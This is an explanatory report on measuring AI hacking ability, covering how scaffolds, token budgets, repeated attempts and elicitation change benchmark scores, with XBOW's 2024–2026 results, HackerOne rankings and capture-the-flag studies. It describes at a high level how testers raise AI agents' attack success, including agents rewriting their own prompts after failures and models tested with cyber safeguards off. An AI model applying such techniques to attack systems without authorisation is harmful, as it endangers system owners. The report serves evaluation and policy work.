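# Snapshots and trends in the commercial measurement of AI hacking

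## What a hacking test measures, and what the dispute is about

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write and run code, which also lets them find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers. Security companies, AI developers, universities and governments have all published tests of this hacking ability. But according to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation for US policymakers, there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating it or tracking it over time.

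Many of the published results are snapshots, which are results for particular models at one time, under conditions that nobody held fixed for later comparison. Fewer belong to trends, which are series of results comparable enough to support a rate of change. Whether the snapshots form a trend, and who deserves credit for the trends that exist, both depend on how the tests work.

### How a test runs

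A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in steps. The tester sets a goal, such as reading a protected file on a server. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it against the target (the program, website or network under attack) and returns the output. The model then uses that output to write the next command, and this repeats until the attack succeeds, the model stops trying or the budget runs out. The budget is usually a cap on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, though some testers cap steps, hours or money instead. A scoring rule then turns the outcome into a number.

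Many targets are capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking puzzles that the attacker solves by finding a hidden string, the "flag". A simple one might be a small web shop with a faulty login form and a flag on the administrator's page. These tasks are easy to score because the scorer only has to check whether the attacker found the string. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, used this format for a set of 104 web tasks.

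Real intrusions involve much more than one puzzle. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, moved beyond public capture-the-flag tasks because they were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders do. AISI turned to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack needs many linked steps. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off. The range also differed from a defended company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching it and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2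 Astra a head start.

### The five parts of a score

It helps to write a test result as

S(model, scaffold, budget, targets, scoring rule).

The headline usually names only the model, but each of the other four terms can move the number a long way.

The scaffold around a model can affect its test result. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a very small language model searched a program for nine planted weaknesses. The model found all nine inside a pipeline with hand-built pattern detection and a library of known exploits. Without the hand-built parts, it found none if a find had to make the program crash and two if pointing to the right line of code was enough, so the scoring rule also affected the result.

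The token budget can matter as much. In an illustration from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a commercial firm that tests models for AI developers, reports hacking scores that vary widely by target. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, or 38%. It averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion tasks. On ten long attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. Those last two figures describe the same runs, but would give readers rather different impressions if reported separately.

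Results also depend on how hard testers try. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through scaffold, prompts, budget and repeated attempts. It isn't a sixth term in the formula because it acts through the other five, but it explains why two competent teams can get different results. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from the non-profit Palisade Research, says that early testers reported success rates of up to 40% on one popular set of capture-the-flag tasks, while another team reached 92% after five weeks of elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

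Now suppose a company publishes one test in January and another the next January. In the first, an old model has a plain scaffold, 2 million tokens and one attempt at each of fifty targets. In the second, a new model has a better scaffold, 10 million tokens, fifty different targets and five attempts at each, and any success counts. The company reports 20% the first time and 65% the second. Suppose also that someone later runs the two missing combinations. All the numbers are invented:

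| | First year's conditions | Second year's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 45% |
| New model | 30% | 65% |

The published rise is 45 points. But the old model would have gained 25 points from the new conditions alone, so under those conditions the new model is only 20 points better:

65 − 20 = (65 − 45) + (45 − 20).

Had the old model scored 70% under the new conditions, the published rise would have concealed a decline.

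How much better the new model is also depends on the test conditions, so the question has a definite answer only when those are specified. The new model leads by 10 points under the first year's conditions and by 20 under the second year's, and both figures are correct. The lead may grow because newer models make better use of a large budget, which is what AISI and Irregular found when they compared models released before and during November 2025.

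One can sometimes correct the published figures without running the missing combinations, but averages alone are rarely enough. If the old model had a 20% chance on every target, five independent attempts would raise its score to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it always solved ten of the fifty targets and never solved the rest, five attempts would leave it at 20%. The published score is the same in both cases, and only the results for each target would distinguish them.

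Holding everything fixed also has a drawback, because a prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about what that model could do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends identical scoring in every comparison but allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose. Giving every model the same scaffold is a different experiment from putting the same effort into finding a good scaffold for each.

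### Who runs the tests, and why

A vendor, meaning a company that sells security products or services and publishes tests of AI hacking, has a commercial reason to measure its whole product. XBOW ended its account of the 104 tasks with an invitation to try its system. A customer wants to know what that system can find today, and has little use for a rerun with last year's scaffold. The numbers measure what a buyer wants to know, and the vendor's commercial interest doesn't make them false.

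Government contractors write for a somewhat different audience. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks models in a "Cyber Weapon Index" and treats the risk as coming from a model combined with its tools and scaffold rather than from the model alone. It urges the United States to speed up its work on AI for both attack and defence.

To decide what controls a model requires, AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, chosen in advance, at which a developer or government commits to act. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra,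 a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted because it could not rule the level out, a standard that takes less evidence to meet than showing that the model had reached it.

Academics tend to want tests that explain something. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) treats measuring offensive skill as the first step towards understanding the risks and improving defences, and proposes benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for leaving out much of what makes live networks difficult.

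Governments want to know what to prepare for, which requires measuring AI's hacking capabilities more than once. AISI has called repeat evaluations "essential" for tracking capabilities, because they let governments revise their response. Without its own benchmarks, a government must take claims about capability "on faith rather than measurement", in the words of a report on AI in cyber defence quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

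Safety non-profits worry most about missing a dangerous ability, so Palisade opened elicitation to outsiders through a contest in which AI agents competed against human teams on twenty challenges over 48 hours. A "safety-motivated evaluator" is any body that tests models mainly to learn whether they could cause serious harm. Examples include AISI and METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

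### Three claims that need separate tests

One account of this history gives the safety-motivated evaluators most of the credit for turning scattered results into something a policymaker can use. The account depends on three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

One claim is that vendors published only snapshots. A single well-documented counterexample would disprove the strict version of this claim, and there are already two possible ones. Booz Allen re-ran its index on newer models and kept the original report unchanged to preserve the baseline. Irregular, which is also a business, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same version of its 226 challenges, and the score rose from 34 to 86. But two models are weak evidence for a rate of change, and a firm that tests models for AI developers has different incentives from one testing its own product.

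Whether snapshots can be combined into a usable trend is a separate question. Even if vendors never meant their results to be compared, an outsider might link two different tests through a model that was given both, much like the old model in the invented table. This works only if the model's scaffold and budget stayed the same or their effects are known, so it depends heavily on what the vendors documented. AISI has observed that evaluators do not consistently report even the limits they place on tokens, steps, cost and time.

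The historical claim is that safety-motivated evaluators introduced fixed-task trends, recorded elicitation and capability thresholds, which would otherwise have been missing or late. Publication dates can largely settle who came first. It is harder to establish what would have happened without these evaluators, and the best available evidence is what other people were building at the time and their reasons for building it. The institutions also don't divide neatly into safety-motivated evaluators and others. AISI has ordinary national-security reasons for its work, and it ran its study of token budgets with Irregular.

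The contrast between moving and fixed targets is also not absolute, because AISI has used both. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two cyber ranges, so the results show a trend in the full sense. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes building progressively harder tests since 2023 to keep pace with the models, so AISI's targets have changed too.

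### What the evidence is for

How good does a series of results have to be? That depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

The conclusion that needs the least evidence is that AI hacking ability is rising. Testing two models on one set of targets can be enough to show this, if the conditions were equal or favoured the older model. Many decisions don't require an estimate of the growth rate. The UK's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, advised strengthening defences in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and that advice did not depend on whether ability doubles every four months or every eight.

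Estimating how fast ability is rising requires several dated results on a scale where equal steps represent equal progress. A rise from 20% to 40% on one set of puzzles may not represent the same progress as a rise from 60% to 80%. The test conditions, or at least their effects, must also stay constant, though they need not let models perform at their best. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI capped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, knowing that the cap understates what they can do.

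Saying when ability will cross a threshold is harder again, because here the level matters as well as the slope. Suppose some measure of ability grows exponentially and doubles every *d* months. If it stands at X₀ today, it will reach a threshold X* after

T = d × log₂(X*/X₀) months.

Suppose the test understates every model by a factor of four. The estimated doubling time is still correct, since the error is the same at every date, but the forecast is two doublings too late, which is a year if *d* is six months. If the understatement grows over time, perhaps because a tight token cap holds back newer models more, the estimated rate is also too slow.

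A correct forecast of a test score is not enough to forecast danger, because thresholds like OpenAI's refer to well-protected real-world systems. Someone also has to argue that success on the test tasks implies success against those systems. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) wanted regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions when evaluating existing models and forecasting future ones. They doubted that many of the assumptions could yet be justified. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues further that capability alone does not determine risk, since practical obstacles may keep attackers from using an ability and the possible harm differs greatly from one ability to another.

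AISI has said explicitly that its trend cannot predict when AI will reach a particular threshold. It also recently misjudged Zero Energy, which it had expected to last "for a lot longer" than it did, as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

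## XBOW's results from 2024 to 2026 on changing targets

XBOW has published scores for its automated penetration tester since July 2024. (A penetration tester, or pentester, breaks into a client's systems with permission and reports the weaknesses.) The scores fell from 85% in summer 2024 to 25% in spring 2025 because the company moved to harder targets, not because its system got worse. They then rose to about 93% by July 2026, but the conditions seem to have changed again.

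### Five human testers and 104 tasks

In its first announcement, XBOW (2024) reported that its system had solved 75% of 543 existing exercises from training providers such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab, and 85% of 104 new tasks. XBOW wanted new tasks because a model might have seen solutions to the existing exercises during training. It gave several pentesting companies a list of the kinds of weakness to cover and let them design the tasks, as Waisman explained in *XBOW validation benchmarks* (2024).

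In August 2024, XBOW published a comparison of its system with five pentesters, ranging from junior to principal, whom it had hired and given 40 hours to solve as many of the 104 tasks as they could. The principal pentester, Federico Muttis, who had over 20 years of experience, solved 85%, the same as the system. The staff pentester, one rank below, solved 59%. Between them, the five pentesters solved 91 tasks (87.5%), compared with the system's 88. The system beat every pentester on the easy and medium tasks but came second to Muttis on the hardest ones.

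XBOW's system finished in 28 minutes, but that isn't directly comparable with the 40 hours, which was the time the humans were allowed. Twenty-eight minutes for 104 tasks is about 16 seconds each, too short for the many steps a web attack takes, so the system almost certainly worked on many tasks at once. XBOW did not publish the total computing time, the number of attempts per task or the name of the model. According to XBOW's 2025 post *Agents Built From Alloys*, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model the company had tried until Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024, so one of those two probably produced the 85%.

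That makes the 85% a poor baseline for measuring progress, because anyone who ran a newer model on the same tasks would not know which conditions to copy.

In November 2024, XBOW put the 104 tasks online for anyone to use. Waisman asked AI developers not to train on them, and XBOW included a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find files containing the tasks and keep them out of training data. Before the release, XBOW could guarantee that no model had seen the tasks, but it could not guarantee this for models trained later.

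### Harder tasks in 2025

By 2025, XBOW's agent was solving so many of the 104 tasks that the set was mostly no longer useful for comparing models, a problem evaluators call saturation. XBOW replaced the set with harder tasks from open-source projects it had already run its system on.

The new tasks tested one part of a pentest. XBOW told the agent which part of a website to attack and what kind of weakness to look for, and gave it 80 actions to demonstrate the weakness. An action could be a terminal command, a Python script or a call to one of XBOW's own tools. Agents sometimes succeeded after more than 80 actions, but XBOW found it more efficient to start a fresh agent without the old one's false assumptions.

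On these tasks, XBOW's success rate rose from 25% to 40% and then to 55% during spring 2025. The company credited a new scaffold design it called an alloy. At each step, the scaffold picks one of two models at random to choose the next action. The models share a single conversation, and each treats the other's messages as its own.

Better models also came out in the same months, so the alloy can't explain the whole rise. *GPT-5 is massively better at offensive cybersecurity (hacking & pen testing)* (Kellogg, 2025) describes a chart on which XBOW plotted single models next to alloys. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 25%, Google's Gemini 2.5 about 32%, and an alloy of the two about 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.0 then scored about 45% alone and 55% in an alloy with Gemini. The best single model's score therefore rose by 20 points over the spring, and mixing models added another 10. These readings are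 rough, since Kellogg put GPT-5 near 85% while XBOW's own text gives 79%, but they are good enough to show that better models and mixing both mattered.

XBOW also ran the best alloy twice on each task and counted the task as solved if either run succeeded, which gave a score of 68.8%. Two independent runs would reach about 80% if the chance of success were 55% on every task, so some tasks must have been much harder for the agent than others. XBOW released the underlying data too.

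This short series is close to a trend. XBOW described the benchmarks as fixed, used a limit of 80 actions and tested models released months apart. In August 2025 it added GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (2025) that the model scored 79%, compared with 55% for the best earlier alloy. They described the tests only as "internal benchmarks" and did not give the action limit or confirm that the tasks were the same as in spring, so the two scores may not be comparable.

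### First place on HackerOne

Tasks built around known bugs don't show whether a system can break into live company websites. In 2025, XBOW tried its system on HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to report security weaknesses, often for a reward called a bounty. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports that the system reached first place in the US ranking, ahead of thousands of human researchers.

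XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports of weaknesses. Companies had resolved 130 of the weaknesses and accepted another 303 without yet fixing them, and 158 reports were new or awaiting review. Of the rest, 208 duplicated earlier reports, and companies marked 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable. Companies had accepted about 41% of the reports with a listed status, a share that could grow as they reviewed more. XBOW also wrote that companies had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own counts contradict this.

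Unlike the benchmarks, the ranking is evidence that the system could find unknown weaknesses in live websites, including a flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product that affected over 2,000 hosts. But progress is hard to measure by rank, because rank also depends on what other researchers submit. The same system would rank higher in a year when they submitted less. The websites change too. Once a company fixes a weakness, nobody can find it again, and if someone else reports it first, the next report counts as a duplicate.

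XBOW also built software to pick the most promising of HackerOne's hundreds of thousands of potential targets, scoring them on signs such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages. Better target selection could therefore raise XBOW's rank without any improvement in hacking, and nobody could rerun the HackerOne test on a newer model. The system found the weaknesses by itself, but XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it.

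### The 2026 benchmark and the missing model

For its 2026 results, XBOW returned to a repeatable benchmark. It uses open-source applications, kept at the versions in which XBOW found real weaknesses, and tests whether an agent can find and exploit those weaknesses. In a black-box test the agent sees only the running website, as most attackers would, while in a white-box test it can also read the source code.

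The main results come from two posts by XBOW's head of AI. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reported the miss rate, the share of known weaknesses that an agent failed to find. GPT-5 missed 40%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Three weeks later, Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reported results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected users. It missed 42% fewer weaknesses than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models had the source code. An attempt passed only if the system produced a validated exploit within 80 actions.

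Claude Opus 4.7 was already out by then, but Ziegler left it off the chart of Mythos's results. An earlier post, *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026), explains why. When Ziegler tested Opus 4.7 with a fixed number of actions, it found noticeably fewer weaknesses than earlier models. In the logs, Opus 4.6 tended to write long scripts that tried several things at once, while Opus 4.7 took small, specific steps, so a limit on actions stopped it after much less work. When Ziegler compared the models by total tokens instead, Opus 4.7 performed better.

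The omission is defensible, because the chart would have made a stronger model look weaker. But it also removed the clearest sign that 80 actions is not an equal budget for every model, and anyone reading the chart as a trend would have wanted to see both measures. Meanwhile, XBOW began changing its prompt to encourage Opus 4.7 to attempt more per action. That is sensible for a company that wants to use the model, but it means the scaffold was also starting to vary with the model.

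The ranking of Mythos and GPT-5.5 also depends on how the budget is measured. The two were fairly close for a given number of actions, but Mythos was far ahead for a given number of output tokens. Mythos was no longer the best choice when models were compared by estimated cost, because the same money would buy many more attempts with a cheaper model. In July 2026, XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* added a model from xAI that eventually solved about 93% of the benchmark, slightly ahead of Mythos and GPT-5.5 at a fixed number of actions. When compared by cost, the xAI model led between roughly $1 and $10, while cheaper models led below that range and GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead above it.

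XBOW itself has treated these results as a trend. *The Rise of Affordable Models* compares GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, with earlier leading models in black-box tests. XBOW judged GLM-5.2 to be about half a year behind and predicted that downloadable models would reach Mythos's level in a similar time. This makes it hard to maintain that vendors published only snapshots. The miss rates offer a way to test whether the series is good enough to support such a forecast.

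### Chaining the miss rates

Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, gave the results as relative changes. GPT-5.5 missed 75% fewer weaknesses than GPT-5 and 44% fewer than Opus 4.6. Together with the finding that Mythos missed 42% fewer than Opus 4.6, this is enough to put all four models on one scale. If GPT-5's miss rate is *m*, then

GPT-5.5 = (1 − 0.75) × *m* = 0.25*m*

Opus 4.6 = 0.25*m* / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.446*m*

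Mythos = (1 − 0.42) × 0.446*m* ≈ 0.259*m*.

The chain needs one absolute number to start from. XBOW has published two for GPT-5: the 79% success rate of August 2025, which implies that it missed 21%, and the 40% miss rate of April 2026. They give very different results:

| Model | Miss rate if GPT-5 missed 21% | Miss rate if GPT-5 missed 40% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 40% |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 17.9% |
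| Mythos Preview | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 10.0% |

The right-hand column is almost certainly the correct one. It matches the 18% and 10% that Ziegler reported directly, and CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* shows that XBOW repeated the 40% and 10% in its mid-year report. It also fits the Grok result better, because XBOW placed GPT-5.5 slightly behind Grok 4.5, which solved 93% of the benchmark. If GPT-5.5 had missed only 5.3%, it would have solved 94.7% and finished ahead. Starting from the August 2025 score would therefore have made every later model look about twice as reliable as XBOW found it to be.

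Even the corrected chain depends on the benchmark, the access to source code and the budget staying the same in every comparison. XBOW's posts support some of these assumptions more strongly than others.

Ziegler wrote in April 2026 that XBOW runs the same benchmark applications against every model it has ever considered. That supports comparisons among the 2026 results, and Ziegler also said that the Mythos test used the same system as the tests of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Using the same applications doesn't explain why GPT-5 scored 79% in one year and 60% in the next. The most likely reason is that XBOW added harder applications and retested GPT-5, which would fit with Ziegler's statement. An improved scaffold is an unlikely cause because it should have raised the score. Different scoring or a different budget could also have lowered it, and XBOW has not said what caused the drop.

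Whether the models had access to source code is less certain. The 42% for Mythos comes from the test without source code, but Ziegler did not specify the access behind the 40%, 18% and 10%, and Ford did not specify it for the relative changes. If those figures combined black-box and white-box tests, the chain would mix two benchmarks with very different results. Ziegler wrote that GPT-5.5 had "effectively killed" the benchmark when it could read the code, so the benchmark was again saturated under that condition.

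Some indirect evidence suggests that the figures are for black-box tests. In XBOW's July comparison, which grew out of mostly black-box tests, GPT-5.5 was only slightly behind a model that missed about 7%. That fits a black-box miss rate near 10% better than one near 20%. If the 10% were an even average of tests with and without source code, the black-box rate would have to be nearly 20%, because GPT-5.5 missed almost nothing with source code.

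XBOW stated a budget of 80 actions for the alloy experiments and for Mythos, but not in the posts that gave GPT-5.5's miss rate and relative gains. Even if the limit was 80 throughout, the Opus 4.7 case shows that 80 actions can amount to very different budgets.

Whatever GPT-5's miss rate *m* was, Mythos missed about 4% more weaknesses than GPT-5.5, because *m* cancels when 0.259*m* is divided by 0.25*m*. The gap is less than half a percentage point, which is too small to rank them. XBOW did not give the number of weaknesses in the benchmark, but with 100 weaknesses and one attempt at each, the standard error of a 10% miss rate would be 3 points. The chain supports a near-tie between Mythos and GPT-5.5, and a large improvement by both over GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

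GPT-5 can link the 2025 results to this scale, but only weakly. One method is to assume that the change in conditions reduced every agent's odds of success (the success rate divided by the miss rate) by the same factor. GPT-5's odds fell from 79/21, or 3.8, to 60/40, or 1.5. The same reduction would lower the spring 2025 agents' success rates from 55% to about 33% and from 25% to about 12%. Another method is to subtract the 19 points that GPT-5 lost, which gives 36% and 6%. The two methods nearly agree for the better agent but differ by a factor of two for the weaker one. Only GPT-5 was tested under both sets of conditions, so nobody can tell which method is closer, and a growth rate for the whole period would depend heavily on the choice.

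### The same 104 tasks with other scaffolds

Other teams kept using XBOW's original 104 tasks after the company stopped, but their scores show that a fixed set of tasks supports few conclusions by itself.

In July 2025, the open-source agent Cyber-AutoAgent solved 45 of 98 tasks, or 46%, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. westonbrown (2025), in *Cyber-AutoAgent v0.1.0 Benchmark Results 7-1-25*, reported that six other tasks did not run. The agent also found the flag in at least four tasks that the scoring software recorded as failures, and counting those would have raised the score to 50%. The write-up gave XBOW's own score on these tasks as 75%, but that was its score on the 543 training exercises.

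Later teams scored far higher. *XBOW Analysis*, by pwnkit, another vendor of automated pentesting, collects the teams' self-reported scores. A few of these appear below, along with three scores from the developers' own pages. Shannon's score is also in its developers' *benchmark results*. The highest scores come from Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* and Penetrify's *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN*.

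| System | Tasks solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-AutoAgent, July 2025 | 45 of 98 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six tasks did not run |
| Cyber-AutoAgent, later version | 84.6% | Several agents under a coordinator |
| MAPTA | 80 of 104 | Several agents, academic project |
| Shannon | 100 of 104 | Could read source code, hints removed from tasks |
| BoxPwnr | 101 of 104 | Pooled results, best single model 81.7% |
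| Cobalt, 2026 | 103 of 104 | Agents tuned to the tasks |
| Penetrify | 104 of 104 | No access to source code |

A trend line through these scores, from 46% to 100%, would combine the effects of better models, better scaffolds, more attempts and easier access. Shannon's agent could read the source code, which made the tasks easier, but its developers had also removed hints that other teams' agents could use, which made them harder. BoxPwnr's 101 counts every task that at least one of many runs solved, and its best single model was 15 points lower. XBOW's 85% from 2024 can't be placed on that line because XBOW never published the conditions behind it.

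Unusually, Cobalt disclosed that it had tuned its agents' prompts, specialisations and definition of success to the 104 tasks and a few well-known practice applications. It never put that version into its product. The agents' benchmark score rose, but they got worse at testing real applications, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the scores to measure real hacking ability.

Cobalt also warned that public tasks end up in AI developers' training data. The 104 tasks have been public since November 2024, and a newer model may have seen them or their solutions despite the canary string. Readers cannot tell from the table how much of the rise came from memorization.

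The tasks have also changed. pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) reports that 39 of the 104 tasks no longer built on a clean machine in April 2026. To run a task, the tester's computer assembles a small web application from a recipe that downloads old system software. For 36 of the 39, the recipe pointed to packages for an old release of Debian, a Linux system, and Debian had since moved those packages to an archive. Changing one line in each recipe would fix these 36. The other three had separate causes, such as a newer installation tool that blocked the deliberately vulnerable software.

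This gave pwnkit's agent three defensible scores. It solved 45 tasks from the original version, which is 43.3% of all 104 but 69.2% of the 65 that built successfully. On a repaired version it solved 91, or 87.5%. pwnkit presented these as results for the same agent on different versions of the benchmark, but the 87.5% combines 74 runs with varying settings. At the 69.2% rate, the agent would have solved about 72 of the repaired tasks in one run. The extra runs probably explain much of the difference of 19 tasks.

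The count of 39 is one vendor's result, though its details are consistent. pwnkit listed every task that failed, including 12 of the first 30 and 21 of the first 50, which matches the numbers that failed in two partial runs a few days earlier. A public copy with repaired build recipes also suggests that other people ran into the same problem. pwnkit's dating is harder to accept, because it placed Debian's move in 2023, a year before XBOW released the tasks, yet Cyber-AutoAgent ran 98 of them in July 2025. Either Cyber-AutoAgent's team had already repaired the recipes or most of the tasks stopped working later than pwnkit thought.

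## How scaffold, budget and effort change a score

In late 2024, the same model solved 30% or 92% of the same hacking tasks, depending on how much effort its testers put in. Testers can improve a model's score by giving it better tools, more tokens or more attempts, by managing its memory, or by combining it with other models. Newer models often gain more from this help than older ones, which makes it harder to work out a trend from the scores.

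### Better tools and more attempts

In CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from 2024, Meta gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would break it. The model had to reply with only the answer, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Meta found that no model did very well.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this made the tasks unrealistically hard, because human researchers test and revise their guesses. They reran two groups of the tests with a scaffold called Naptime. It gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger (a tool for inspecting a program as it runs), and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. On buffer overflows, where an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

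They also measured the effects of tools and attempts separately:

| Buffer overflow score | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the tools helped far more than the extra attempts. With Meta's prompt, every success was a partial solution, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 with further attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools. Smaller models struggled to chain several tool calls, and the prompt also left out that the task required exploiting a weakness. Adding this in one sentence raised the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

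Under Meta's conditions, the two models in the table were practically tied, even after 20 attempts. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored almost five times as high as the other model. A tester who kept the original prompt to keep results comparable would have missed nearly all of that difference.

Naptime's other headline gain, from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory-corruption tasks, had several causes. Glazunov and Brand added more reliable crash detection, which alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt from 0.16 to 0.32. Naptime's tools then added only 0.04 on one attempt but 0.34 over 20 attempts, so they helped more when the model had more attempts. Some tasks also had an unintended shortcut, and the score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 when Glazunov and Brand removed it.

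Palisade Research's five weeks of elicitation had a similar effect on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles at high-school level. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported a 95% success rate, against 29%, 40% and 72% from earlier teams. Those teams used different models and did not all count the same tasks. Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which depended on web pages that were no longer available. If the team that scored 72% had solved none of those 15, it would have scored 85% on the rest.

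GPT-4o's results on those 85 tasks allow a cleaner comparison. With a plain scaffold that allowed ten steps, it solved 26 tasks (30%) in one attempt and 43 (50%) with ten attempts. Palisade then gave it more software, up to 30 steps and a full record of what it had done. It also had the model make a plan, and write out its reasoning before each action. With these changes and five attempts, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks (92%). Palisade got the 95% by having a stronger model, o1-preview, write the plan.

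No single change explains much of GPT-4o's gain from 30% to 92%. The final version solved only three fewer tasks without the planning step, three fewer without the extra software, and four fewer when cut back to ten steps. The agent may have solved some tasks from memory, since it occasionally submitted the flag of an unrelated task. But GPT-4o had the same training at both scores, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

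In the plain scaffold, the older GPT-4 solved 40 tasks and GPT-4o solved 26, so anyone who used that scaffold to track progress would have recorded a decline.

Extra attempts help a real attacker only if the target allows them. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer, from targets that record past attempts, such as a login page that locks after several failures. They tested how far an attacker could improve a freely available model with eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The best method raised the model's success rate on 36 InterCode tasks from 58% to above 81%.

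In that method, the model rewrote its own instructions after each failure and tried again, which worked better than repeating the attempt with the same instructions. The method works only against a target that resets. If the target doesn't reset, the attacker has to prepare in advance, for example by training the model on its own earlier successes. Wei and colleagues trained the model this way on only 33 successful runs, and it got better at tasks it had not trained on.

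### More tokens and a managed memory

Larger token budgets used to make little difference. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports tests that several governments ran on two unnamed models. Neither model gained anything from a budget above about 1 million tokens. One of them often got stuck repeating itself, so more tokens would not have helped it. In 55% of its runs it restated almost the same reasoning from one step to the next, and in 29% it repeated an identical action at least three times in a row.

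AISI and Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models released in November 2025 improved more with the larger budgets than older models did, though both improved. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Runs with budgets this large need a way to manage memory, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. AISI used compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary and the model continues from there. The model rereads its record at every step, and those tokens count toward the budget, so the budget runs out quickly. A model that reads 100,000 tokens per step would use up 50 million in about 500 steps.

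AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, where success rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, the budget grows by a factor of 25, or

log₂(25) ≈ 4.6 doublings,

and 25 points spread over 4.6 doublings is about 5.4 points each. For a budget of *B* million tokens, this gives

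success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4 × log₂(*B*/2) points.

At 10 million tokens, the formula gives about 17.5%, so half of the gain comes after that point. Reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or roughly 660 million tokens per attempt. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since it gives negative scores below about 1 million tokens and scores above 100% at very large budgets.

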